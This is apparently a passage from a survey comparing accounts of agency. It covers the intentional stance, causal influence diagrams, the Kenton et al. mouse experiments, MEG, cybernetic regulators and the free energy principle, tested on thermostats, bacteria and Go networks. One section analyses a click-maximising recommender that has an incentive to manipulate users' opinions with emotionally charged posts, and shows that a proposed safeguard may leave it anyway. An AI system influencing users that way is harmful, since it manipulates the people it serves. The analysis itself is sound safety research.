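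Dennett concedes that two observers can interpret the same person differently and both be right. They may even disagree about what the person will do in an important situation. Whoever predicts wrongly can count it as one of the errors that both expect to make, and the two may do equally well over many predictions. Dennett sees no deeper fact that must settle which interpretation is correct.

Scientific fields can differ in a similar way. In *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, Hallgren (2026) gives the example of a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest path through a maze to food. Developmental biologists describe it as pursuing a goal, and control theorists describe it as a minimal agent that corrects errors by feedback. Cognitive scientists would probably deny that it is an agent because it lacks memory and mental representations. Hallgren argues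 that each description makes good predictions in some contexts. By Dennett's standard, all three fields could be describing real patterns and still disagree about whether the slime mould is an agent.

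## Agents as systems that adapt when the effects of their actions change

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. They propose to test for this by experiment, because a goal could fit a system only by coincidence even if it predicts everything the system does. Their definition builds on causal influence diagrams, which researchers use to work out what an agent with known choices and goals has reason to do.

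### Causal influence diagrams and incentives

A causal influence diagram consists of variables joined by arrows, which show direct influence and never form a loop. The modeller sorts the variables into three types: decision variables, whose values the agent chooses; utility variables, whose sum the agent tries to maximize; and chance variables, which are all the rest. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent knows that variable's value when it chooses.

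Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to study what optimal policies have in common. They define four properties that a variable X can have:

| Property | Question |
|---|---|
| Value of information | Could the agent do better if it knew X before choosing? |
| Response incentive | Does every optimal policy respond to changes in X? |
| Value of control | Could the agent do better if it could set X? |
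| Instrumental control incentive | Does the agent's choice affect its utility by way of X? |

In one example, a university uses a program to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race influences which school an applicant attended, and the school influences later grades, while gender has no effect on grades. An optimal program may therefore respond to race, even though race is not one of its inputs, but it has no incentive to respond to gender. Withholding the school removes the response incentive for race. Race then has value of information, so a program later given applicants' race would use it.

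Another example is a system that recommends posts and gets utility from clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence what the user clicks on. The user's original opinions have value of control, because some users are easier to please than others, but the system can't change them. It can change the user's later opinions, so it may have an instrumental control incentive to do so, for example by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

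Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility. "Allows" means that the incentive exists for some choice of probabilities and utilities that fits the diagram. Checking the arrows can therefore rule an incentive out, but it can't measure how strong one is. It also depends on the modeller having marked the right variables as decisions and utilities.

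### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues want to discover the decisions and utilities by experiment. They illustrate their method with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right (D), which affects where it ends up (X), and its position affects whether it gets cheese (U). The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

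A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The second term covers the times when it slips to the left and finds the cheese there. Choosing left gives a probability of only 0.3. Changing either the ice or the location of the cheese can reverse this:

| Chance of going the intended way | Chance that cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
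|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

If the mouse always goes right under the original conditions, it might want cheese or it might have a habit of turning right. An experimenter can find out which by changing the conditions and checking whether the mouse's policy changes. To represent this test, the model needs mechanism variables, each of which determines how an ordinary variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of X is the slipperiness of the ice, the mechanism of U is the probability that the cheese is on the right, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's policy. Kenton and colleagues adapted these models from the mechanised games in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023).

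The mouse must also have a chance to learn about the change. Suppose it plays many rounds and adapts its policy only between them. Making the ice more slippery in every round changes a mechanism, and the mouse can adapt. Placing the mouse on the left in a single round changes only its position, and its policy stays the same.

A mouse that wants cheese will adapt to changes in both the ice and the location of the cheese. Two further experiments show which of these matters to it for its own sake:

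- The experimenter gives out cheese with the same probability wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a way to get cheese.
- The experimenter moves the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses. The mouse stops adapting to the location of the cheese, so it had been adapting because its choice made a difference.

Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from one mechanism to another "terminal" if it remains when the first mechanism's variable no longer affects anything downstream, but disappears when the second mechanism's variable no longer affects anything downstream. The arrow from the mechanism of U to the policy is terminal, so D is a decision and U is a utility. The arrow from the ice to the policy is not terminal, so X is a chance variable.

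### The algorithms and their assumptions

The general method consists of three algorithms:

1. Find the arrows. Hold all the variables fixed except two, change one of the two, and see whether the other responds. Repeat this for every pair, including the mechanism variables, and then use the cutting experiments to find the terminal arrows.
2. Find the agents. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities linked by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.
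3. Work backwards. Given a diagram with its decisions and utilities already marked, derive which mechanisms each policy should respond to.

The main theorem states that the first two algorithms recover the correct diagram, including which agent each decision and utility belongs to, under five assumptions:

- Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and contains at least one of each.
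- Agents maximise expected utility in every situation, whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms.
- Agents choose between equally good policies in a fixed order of preference, so they never switch without a reason.
- Terminal arrows enter only the mechanisms of decisions.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

Two other theorems concern translation between marked diagrams and diagrams of mechanisms. Under the same assumptions, applying the third algorithm to a marked diagram and then the second to the result returns the original diagram. Applying them in the opposite order to a diagram of mechanisms also returns the original, provided that every mechanism that responds to another has a terminal arrow entering it.

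For systems that meet the assumptions, the causal test therefore finds exactly the decisions that expected utility theory would describe. But the assumptions partly guarantee this agreement, because the second makes every agent an ideal maximiser and the fourth rules out false positives. If some of the assumptions fail, the method can still find decisions whose consequences matter enough to shape the policy, but it may also mark other variables as decisions.

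The first assumption rules out some cases of practical interest. Suppose a robot helps a human and both have the same utility, but only the human knows what that utility depends on. The robot has to learn this by watching the human. The second algorithm assigns the human's and the robot's decisions to one agent, because they all lead to the same utility.

### A recommender that looked safe

Everitt and colleagues had suggested that designers could stop the recommender from manipulating its users by rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user, rather than for actual clicks. In the new diagram, no path leads from the posts through the user's later opinions to the utility, so the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on those opinions.

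Kenton and colleagues found that this conclusion depends on how the designers train the click model. Designers commonly train it on records of what past users clicked on. If posts changed people's opinions differently, the records would be different, and so would the model's predictions. A recommender trained on those predictions would then choose different posts. Its policy therefore adapts to how posts change people's opinions, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as goal-directed influence on users.

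Everitt and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in the original proposal. They specified that the model must predict what a user unaffected by earlier posts would click on, and suggested training it on posts offered individually. But the same diagram fits training with or without this precaution, and only training with it is safe. Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can rely on the arrows between ordinary variables only when no mechanism other than a policy responds to another mechanism.

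### Two complaints about compression

Orseau and colleagues compare how well goals and habits account for a system's behaviour, which amounts to asking whether the behaviour can be described more briefly in terms of a goal. Kenton and colleagues object that this can't work when only a few behaviours are possible. For example, a choice between left and right takes one bit to describe, so a description in terms of goals can't be shorter.

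Under the formulas of Orseau and colleagues, if a mouse goes right 20 times in the same situation, this record has a probability of 1/21 whether the mouse has a habit or wants cheese that is usually on the right. The two descriptions fit equally well however long the mouse keeps going right. If the cheese instead moves to the left after ten rounds and the mouse immediately switches sides, the same formulas favour the goal by about 185,000 to one, provided cheese is the only goal considered. The first case doesn't distinguish the habit from the goal because the environment never changes, so a method based on compression could also benefit from experiments that change it.

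The other complaint about compression is that it depends only on what a system actually does, so a system whose behaviour is optimal by accident may count as an agent. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water optimally, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider, so Kenton and colleagues do not consider it an agent.

The rock is a weak counterexample because, like Dennett's lectern, it is no easier to describe in terms of goals. A device with many fixed responses that all happen to serve a goal is a stronger one. Such a device would be an extraordinary coincidence unless someone or something had selected its responses. If they were selected, whether the device counts as an agent depends on where the observer draws the boundary of the system. For example, a plumber who cut a stone to fit the pipe would have cut a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the plumber and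 the stone together would be an agent, although the stone alone would not. Kenton and colleagues treat thermostats and trained policies in this way.

In a forum discussion of Kenton and colleagues' work, a commenter asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. A co-author replied that humans would have different reflexes if they had evolved in a different world, so a reflex reflects a decision by evolution. The co-author suggested calling systems that are agents in themselves "proper agents". Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably would not.

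### Choosing the mechanisms and variables

MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the causal definition, compare it with MEG in an appendix. Their main objection is that the definition doesn't determine which variables are mechanisms. In their mouse example, the algorithms find no agent if the observer draws the model without mechanism variables, but they find one if the observer labels some of the variables as mechanisms, although the two models are essentially the same. The mouse's MEG is the same in both models.

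Kenton and colleagues answer that repetition gives a natural way to divide the variables. Suppose a gambler plays slot machines for two rounds. The choice and the payout take new values each round, while the odds of the machines stay the same. The gambler's policy in the second round depends on what happened in the first, which depended on the odds. If we leave the first round out of the diagram and merge the mechanisms of the two rounds, an arrow from the odds to the policy remains.

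The division between mechanisms and ordinary variables works for a system that meets the same situation many times and changes its policy slowly. But a critic in the forum discussion pointed out that people can change their policy after a single event, and that others can plan for this. Ordinary variables would then influence mechanisms within a round, and the two could no longer be separated cleanly.

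The causal definition also gives only a yes or a no, because the first algorithm draws an arrow if the policy changes at all. A mouse that chooses the better side 51% of the time, even after the cheese moves, passes the test, and so does a mouse that always chooses the better side. Their MEG scores differ widely, at about 0.0002 for the first mouse and 0.69 for the second.

MacDermott and colleagues add that their measure, MEG, is easier to apply, whereas the causal method is theoretical. A co-author of the causal definition largely accepts this, and argues that the definition is useful because someone could run the experiments in principle, which helps to make informal arguments precise. However, a goal may have a high MEG only because it correlates with the real goal in the situations the system encounters. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring MEG under interventions might solve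 this problem, but leave it for future work.

The results also depend on which variables the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer whose blueprint determines what kind of thermometer the factory makes and whether its readings are correct.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | blueprint | correctness |
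| Thermometer, correctness | thermometer | correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

All three descriptions are reasonable, and each contains an agent. One author expects that leaving out detail can change how many agents a model contains, but will usually not change whether it contains any.

### Agents made of other agents

In a common design for learning programs, called actor-critic, the number of agents can depend on how detailed the model is. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor uses those predictions to choose an action. In a detailed model, the algorithms find two agents. The actor's utility is the predicted reward and the critic's depends on the accuracy of its predictions, so neither has the reward itself as its utility. Yet the program as a whole appears to pursue reward. Kenton and colleagues described it at a coarser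 level as one agent that maximises reward, but did not explain what justifies this description.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) treats a coarse model as valid if interventions have the same effects in it as in the detailed model, after we translate both the interventions and the results between the two models. The paper proves that the one-agent model of the actor-critic program meets this condition.

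Jørgensen and colleagues call a variable an agent for a given utility function if its mechanism always adopts a policy that is best for that function, given all the other mechanisms. Every policy is best for a constant utility function, so even the rock in the pipe would qualify. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it behaves differently under at least two settings of the other mechanisms. They also prove that parts that never adapt cannot combine into a non-trivial agent, under certain conditions on how the coarse model summarises the detailed one.

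They then tested whether countries behave like agents, using a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. The citizens of each country voted on how much to pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with its own utility function. They compared these predictions with a baseline that always predicted the original levels.

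| Voting system | Error with countries as agents | Error of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (voters pay for the costs their votes impose on others) | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator (one citizen, picked at random, decides) | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating countries as agents removed about 90% or more of the error under the first two systems. Under the random dictator, it did slightly worse than the baseline, though a different form of utility function might have done better. The experiment treats agency as a matter of degree, rather than the yes or no of the causal definition. It measures how well a goal predicts behaviour under interventions, which combines the causal account with the intentional stance.

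Other recent work measures how well a system adapts. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an agent as a map from interventions to policies, and calls it robustly capable if the policy is optimal under every intervention. The rock is not robustly capable, but it still counts as an agent because a map can give the same policy for every intervention.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a graded version based on regret, which is the difference in expected utility between the agent's policy and the best policy under a given intervention. A mouse that keeps going right after the cheese moves to the left has a regret of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A mouse that always switches has a regret of 0, and one that chooses the better side 51% of the time has a regret of about 0.2. Regret thus distinguishes between mice that get the same result on the yes-or-no test. But calculating it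 requires a known utility function, which Kenton and colleagues designed their algorithms partly to discover.

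## Agents as controllers and regulators

The causal test is whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Control theory deals with a simpler response, in which a system corrects for whatever pushes a quantity away from its target. People built such regulators long before anyone had a theory of them. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes a 1624 letter about the inventor Cornelis Drebbel's furnace, which could hold its fire at any chosen temperature.

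### Purpose as negative feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) classified behaviour by what an outside observer can detect, ignoring the system's internal structure. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

The classification calls behaviour active if the system supplies the energy for it, and purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a final condition. Purposeful behaviour is "teleological" if it uses negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the system's next action according to how far the system still is from the goal.

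| Example | Classification |
|---|---|
| Soaring bird | passive, because the air supplies the energy |
| Clock | orderly but not purposeful, because it moves towards no final condition |
| Snake striking at a frog | purposeful without feedback, because the strike is too fast to correct |
| Amoeba following a source | feedback without prediction |
| Cat chasing a mouse | feedback with prediction, because the cat heads for where the mouse will be |

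A machine guided by feedback may correct too strongly when it overshoots its target, swinging further each time until it misses altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. These patients have a purpose even though they spill the water, but a definition of agency that requires successful regulation would exclude them.

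The philosopher Richard Taylor objected to nearly everything in the paper. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that the paper's definition of behaviour covers even a motionless object, as long as other things move around it. A more serious objection concerns goals that do not exist. Taylor observed that people can seek the Holy Grail although there may be no Grail, and so nothing to send back signals (Nahas, 2025, *Organisms as Agents*).

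Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950) with the example of a car that follows a man down a road to run him over. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if a mechanism were steering instead of a person. The example defends the comparison between people and machines, but it doesn't explain the search for the Grail, where the goal is missing. An engineer can deal with missing goals by storing the target inside the controller. A thermostat can have a target of 30 degrees in a room that never gets above 25, but an observer who looks only at its behaviour will see a heater that is always on.

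Hans Jonas and several other European philosophers asked whose goal a control system pursues. Nahas summarises their view as the claim that a purpose must originate in an agent, who benefits when the system achieves it. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees because the occupants want it to, and nothing goes well or badly for the thermostat. Jonas thought organisms are different because their metabolism gives them a stake in their own survival. No test of a system's policy can answer this objection, because the objection does not depend on how the system responds to its inputs.

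### How many responses a regulator needs

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and leading figure in cybernetics, published a law in 1956 about how many responses a regulator needs. Suppose the weather cools a room by 0, 1 or 2 degrees an hour, and a heater can warm it by the same amounts. The table shows the net change.

| Cooling by the weather | Heater adds 0 | Heater adds 1 | Heater adds 2 |
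|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Suppose the weather changes a room's temperature in one of three ways. A heater with three matching settings can cancel each change and keep the net change at 0. With two settings, at least two different net changes will occur over time, and with one setting, three will. Ashby's law of requisite variety generalises this. If each fixed response gives a different outcome for every disturbance, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

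The law gives only the minimum variety a regulator needs. A heater that picks among its three settings at random has enough variety but does not regulate. The law also does not apply to a room so well insulated that the weather has no effect on it. In such a room, a jammed heater can hold the temperature as steadily as any other.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, tried to prove that successful regulation also requires a model. Their theorem involves a set S of states of the system under regulation, a set R of the regulator's responses, and a set Z of outcomes. Each state and response together determine an outcome. The states occur with fixed probabilities, and a regulator is a rule p(R | S) that gives the probability of each response in each state. It is optimal if no other rule gives the outcomes a lower entropy:

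H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy is 0 if the same outcome always occurs, and it is higher when the outcomes are more varied and more evenly spread.

According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator is a "model" of the system only in the sense that a mapping h from S to R relates its responses to the system's states. The regulator therefore always gives the same response to the same state.

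To prove it, suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes gives two responses to the same state, and that they lead to different outcomes. Using one response slightly more often and the other slightly less can make the probabilities of the two outcomes more unequal, which lowers the entropy. For example, going from probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4 lowers it from 1 bit to 0.97. The regulator was therefore not optimal, so all the responses that an optimal regulator uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome. We can keep one of them and drop the others without affecting the outcomes, which leaves a mapping from states to responses.

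The paper's title overstates this result. Suppose a heater has two buttons that each add 2 degrees, and on the coldest days it picks one at random. It regulates the temperature perfectly, but its responses are not a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that such regulators are possible and call them unnecessarily complex.

The mapping can also be trivial. If one setting gave the same outcome whatever the weather, a heater stuck on that setting would be optimal, and its constant output would count as a model of the weather. Low entropy also does not mean that the regulator reaches a particular target. If the heater in the table could also add 3 degrees, it could warm the room by exactly 1 degree every hour, and this would count as equally good regulation as keeping the temperature constant.

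Conant and Ashby were mainly interested in regulators that detect a disturbance before it causes an error. For example, when cold air blows over a cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold, and the cow produces more heat before its blood cools. *Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) describes a similar response in the bacterium *E. coli*, which suppresses its respiration genes when the temperature rises, in anticipation of a fall in oxygen. Conant and Ashby considered a regulator inferior if it responds only to errors, because it can't act until an error has occurred.

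### The internal model principle

A controller that responds only to errors can still eliminate them over time if it has the right kind of memory. In 1976 the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the internal model principle for linear systems, in which the effects of separate inputs add up. If a controller drives the error to zero for every disturbance of a certain kind, and still does so when the properties of the machinery change slightly, then it must use feedback from the error and contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

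Suppose a room without heating would stay 4 degrees below its target, and each unit of heating raises it by 1 degree. If uₜ is the heating at step t, the error is eₜ = uₜ − 4. We can compare two controllers:

- A proportional controller provides heating equal to half the last shortfall, so uₜ₊₁ = −½eₜ.
- An integral controller adds half the last shortfall to its current heating, so uₜ₊₁ = uₜ − ½eₜ.

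| Step | Error with proportional control | Error with integral control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −4 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 |
| 4 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −2.75 | −0.25 |
| Eventually | −2.67 | 0 |

The proportional controller heats only while there is an error, so it can never remove the error completely. The integral controller's heating approaches 4 and stays there, because its rule becomes uₜ₊₁ = uₜ once the error is 0. A constant disturbance follows the same rule, so the controller's memory of its previous heating level is its internal model of the disturbance.

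A controller with the figure of 4 built in could cancel the disturbance immediately, without feedback. But if the heater lost a fifth of its power, that controller would leave the room 0.8 degrees too cold, while an integral controller would raise the heater setting to 5 and remove the error. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls smoothly once a day, a controller needs an internal oscillation with the same period.

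Unlike Conant and Ashby's theorem, the internal model principle describes what happens inside the controller. But it covers a narrower class of regulators. It excludes an ordinary on-off thermostat, which is not linear and lets the temperature swing around the target instead of bringing the error to zero.

### Beliefs for every successful regulator

Researchers in artificial life have produced many systems that perform tasks without any apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) account for these systems in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* by defining a model differently. Under their definition, a system has a model if an observer can assign a belief to each of its internal states so that the beliefs change as a reasoner's would when new information arrives.

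In the theorem, the system and its environment change in discrete steps according to fixed, deterministic rules. The observer chooses a "good set" of combined states that count as success. The system is a good regulator if the good set contains a regulating set, a non-empty set of states that the system and environment never leave once they are in it.

For example, suppose a thermostat stores only its last reading, which is "cold" at 19 degrees or below and "warm" at 20 or above. After a cold reading it heats the room by 1 degree, and after a warm one it lets the room cool by 1 degree. The observer wants the temperature to stay between 18 and 21. One regulating set is (cold, 18), (cold, 19), (warm, 20) and (warm, 21). The belief assigned to each reading is the list of temperatures paired with it.

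| Last reading | Belief about the temperature | Possible temperatures one step later | If the next reading is cold | If the next reading is warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 18 or 19 | 19 or 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Warm | 20 or 21 | 19 or 20 | 19 | 20 |

After two cold readings in a row, a reasoner would conclude that the temperature is 19, but the thermostat's belief is still "18 or 19". Virgo and colleagues allow a belief to lose information in this way, as long as it never excludes a state consistent with the evidence.

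The theorem states that a system is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as acting on consistent beliefs that its goal is met. The proof matches the parts of the two descriptions:

1. The system and environment never leave the regulating set. This means that if the current temperature is one the thermostat "believes" possible, the next temperature will fit its next belief. The beliefs therefore update consistently.
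2. The regulating set is non-empty. This means that at least one internal state comes with a belief that some state of the environment could satisfy.
3. Every member of the regulating set is good. This means that whatever the system believes possible also meets its goal.

The observer is essential because the system's dynamics do not determine its goal or which regulating set to use. The smaller set of (cold, 19) and (warm, 20) also works for the same thermostat, but with that set the thermostat is certain of the temperature after every reading. The observer also decides where the system ends and which environment its beliefs are about. The theorem applies even to an imaginary environment, if the system could regulate it.

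Some of the models are trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the belief assigned to it never changes, however complicated its surroundings are. At the opposite extreme is a detective, whose beliefs change with each new clue. Virgo and colleagues expect many systems of interest to lie between these extremes, but they do not define a measure of how trivial a model is.

Taylor wanted to explain purposeful behaviour by an agent's desires and beliefs. If an observer may assign the beliefs and goals in this way, every successful regulator, including the doorstop, meets the requirement to have them.

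### Survival as the goal

One way to limit the observer's freedom is to treat a system's continued existence as its goal. The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, starts from the observation that anything that lasts must stay within a limited range of states. It uses a model p of how hidden states y relate to sensory signals s, and a belief q about the hidden states. Their variational free energy is:

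F = −log p(s) + KL(q, p(y | s))

The first term measures how surprising the signals are under the model. The second, which is never negative, measures how far q is from the best possible belief given those signals. A system can lower F by improving its beliefs or by acting to make its signals less surprising. For example, a low body temperature is surprising under a model of a healthy person, so shivering lowers F. According to the principle, systems that persist behave as if they minimise F.

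Horibe and Suzuki object that the observer may supply the model. Even a simple feedback device can fit the principle under a suitable model, although nothing inside the device implements that model.

Other definitions place conditions on how a system persists. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde (2009) require an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings through its own activity. It must also be a source of its interactions with those surroundings, and regulate those interactions by norms that arise from its own organisation. A bacterium that swims towards sugar qualifies, because it builds its own membrane and uses the sugar to maintain itself.

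Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert (2018) propose measuring how much a system's survival depends on information about its environment. They scramble the statistical connection between the system and its environment, then calculate how much less likely the system is to maintain itself. A bacterium whose internal record of sugar levels no longer matched its surroundings might swim the wrong way and starve. A rock's temperature also carries information about its surroundings, but scrambling that connection would not normally make the rock break up sooner.

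The main objection to these definitions is that they leave little room for goals other than survival. Nahas makes a similar complaint about theories that base purpose on how organisms maintain themselves. Pacific salmon die soon after swimming upriver to spawn, so this behaviour does not prolong their lives. A Go program can play to win with great skill even though losing does it no harm.

### Where control theory draws the line

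Under the negative-feedback criterion, a system is an agent only if its outputs depend on the gap between some quantity and its target in a way that tends to narrow the gap. A thermostat meets this criterion when it works but not when it is jammed. An experimenter can test for such feedback by pushing the quantity away from the target and observing the system's response.

A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push, so returning to a target is not enough to make something an agent. The marble does not supply its own energy, so the 1943 classification excludes it. But Nahas notes that in 1950 Rosenblueth and Wiener extended purposeful behaviour to some passive objects, such as a compass needle, and it is hard to see why the marble would not count too.

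Which systems qualify also depends on what counts as regulation. If keeping the combined state good is enough, a doorstop qualifies. If the system must maintain itself, the bacterium qualifies but the thermostat does not. The definitions in the two classic papers also give different results for a heater that follows an outdoor thermometer and never measures the room. Conant and Ashby would call it an ideal regulator if it cancelled every change in the weather. Rosenblueth and colleagues would not call its behaviour teleological, because it receives no signals from its goal.

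## The five accounts applied to the same systems

The accounts rarely agree on any of the eight test systems. In the table, an asterisk marks a verdict that an account's own authors state. The other entries come from applying the definitions to cases those authors did not judge. The intentional stance has two columns, one for the choice between "agent" and "device" and one for MEG. Nobody can compute a Legg–Hutter score exactly, so the entries in that column are estimates.

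| System | Expected utility | Legg–Hutter score | Agent or device | MEG | Causal test | Control theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | nothing to choose | low | device* | 0 | no | no |
| Rock blocking a pipe | nothing to choose | low | undecided | 0 | no* | only trivially |
| Thermostat | best for comfort | low | borderline* | 0.69 for comfort | no alone, yes with its design process* | regulator |
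| Jammed thermostat | best for heat | low | depends on the goals considered | 0 for comfort, 0.69 for heat | no | not a regulator |
| Bacterium | rough fit to feeding | low | borderline | small, for food | no alone, yes with its evolution | regulator |
| Game-playing network | good fit to winning | low | agent* | high for winning | no alone, yes with its training | only in a broad sense |
| Trained policy that no longer learns | fits its reward if training worked | depends on its training | depends on the task | usually high for its reward | usually no alone, yes with its training* | depends on the task |
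| Language model | mixed | probably higher | depends on the task | depends on the target | partly, within a conversation | only in a loop with tools |

The criteria come closest to agreeing on the falling stone. Orseau and colleagues point out that someone who says the stone wants to reach the ground must still explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws already predict that path. The stone's MEG is 0 if the observer counts only the one path that physics allows. The criteria agree less clearly on the rock. If staying put is its only possible output, the device and agent mixtures both predict it with probability 1, so an observer who starts out 50% confident that the rock is an agent stays at 50%. The rock also counts as a regulator under the widest definition, as a doorstop does.

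### The thermostat in full

Suppose the room is cold or warm with equal chance and the heater is on or off. The utility function for comfort favours heating the room only when it is cold. To find the MEG for comfort, we compare the thermostat with policies that make the right choice with some probability q, which is the same whether the room is cold or warm. A working thermostat is always right, so q = 1 predicts it perfectly and the average log probability is 0. A uniform guess gives ln ½, or −0.69. The thermostat's MEG is the difference, 0.69, which is the maximum for a choice between two options.

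A thermostat jammed "on" is right when the room is cold and wrong when it is warm. The average log probability of its outputs is ½ ln q + ½ ln(1 − q), which is highest at q = ½, where it equals −0.69. This is no better than guessing, so its MEG for comfort is 0. For the goal "as hot as possible", however, "on" is always the right choice and the jammed thermostat scores 0.69. (Some goal will always fit a device like this.)

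The jammed thermostat's score of 0 for comfort also depends on the weather. If the room is cold on nine steps out of ten, the thermostat is right 90% of the time and its MEG for comfort is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + ln 2, or about 0.37. In a room that is always cold, it scores 0.69, the same as a working thermostat.

Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge" because "start heating if it is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the setting". Their gridworld formulas give a similar result. A thermostat that is right on ten cold steps and ten warm ones has the same kind of record as the mouse that found the cheese ten times on each side, so it is an agent with probability 0.85 if comfort is the only goal considered. The probability falls to 0.54 if comfort is one of five equally likely goals and the others fit badly, and to 0.49 with a sixth such goal.

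If the observer considers comfort and heat equally likely goals, each thermostat is an agent with probability 0.74. If the observer considers only comfort, the jammed thermostat is almost certainly a device.

If someone rewires the heater so that "on" cools the room, keeping the room comfortable requires "off" when it is cold and "on" when it is warm, but the thermostat behaves as before. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Including the design process does not make the jammed thermostat an agent, because its output comes from a fault that nobody designed.

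| | Working thermostat | Jammed "on" | Working thermostat, rewired heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility for comfort | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| MEG for comfort | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Narrows the gap between room and target | yes | no | no |

MEG stays at 0.69 after the rewiring because consistent failure scores as high as consistent success. The control-theory classification changes, although the thermostat itself is unchanged, because the same switching now pushes the room away from its target. Whether something regulates therefore depends on the machinery it is connected to.

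### The bacterium, the Go network and the frozen policy

The bacterium *E. coli* swims forward for a while, then tumbles and sets off in an effectively random direction. It cannot steer, but it can compare the current concentration of a chemical with an earlier one and adjust how often it tumbles, as *Run-and-Tumble Particles Learning Chemotaxis* (2025) describes. Comparing over time matters because the cell is only about two micrometres long, while the concentration may change over millimetres. *Bacterial self-organisation and computation* credits Macnab and Koshland with proposing this simple form of memory in 1972.

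The rule "tumble less while the sugar is rising" is about as short as the goal "find sugar", so the bacterium is another borderline case for Orseau and colleagues. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) likewise treats simple organisms as rule-following systems and notes that goals may be only a useful way for observers to describe these organisms.

The bacterium's MEG for food is above 0 but probably small. Suppose it heads towards the sugar as often as away from it, and keeps swimming 90% of the time when heading towards it and 60% of the time when heading away. If it should keep swimming in the first case and tumble in the second, and both matter equally, it chooses correctly 65% of the time, which gives an MEG of about 0.05.

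*Semantic Information in MC* (2024) calls bacterial navigation an adaptive system because the cell uses information about its surroundings to improve its chances of survival. The causal test requires the rule the cell follows to adapt as well. If the sugar became poisonous, a cell that followed the same rule would still swim towards it. Natural selection could change the rule over many generations, so the bacterium passes only if its evolution is counted as part of the system. It qualifies more clearly under control theory, because it corrects its course by feedback. It also maintains itself, which some versions of that account require.

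The accounts disagree more sharply about AlphaGo's policy network. Orseau and colleagues observe that a mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is short. But if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, the network would still play for more territory. Only retraining would change its policy, so the network considered without its training process fails the causal test.

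The Go network's MEG is hard to compare with the thermostat's. A Go board has 361 points, so the opening move alone could score up to ln 361, or 5.9. If ten opening moves were equally good and the network always chose one of them, it would score 3.6. A cut-off of 1 would therefore include the network but exclude every device that makes a single choice between two options, however well it chose.

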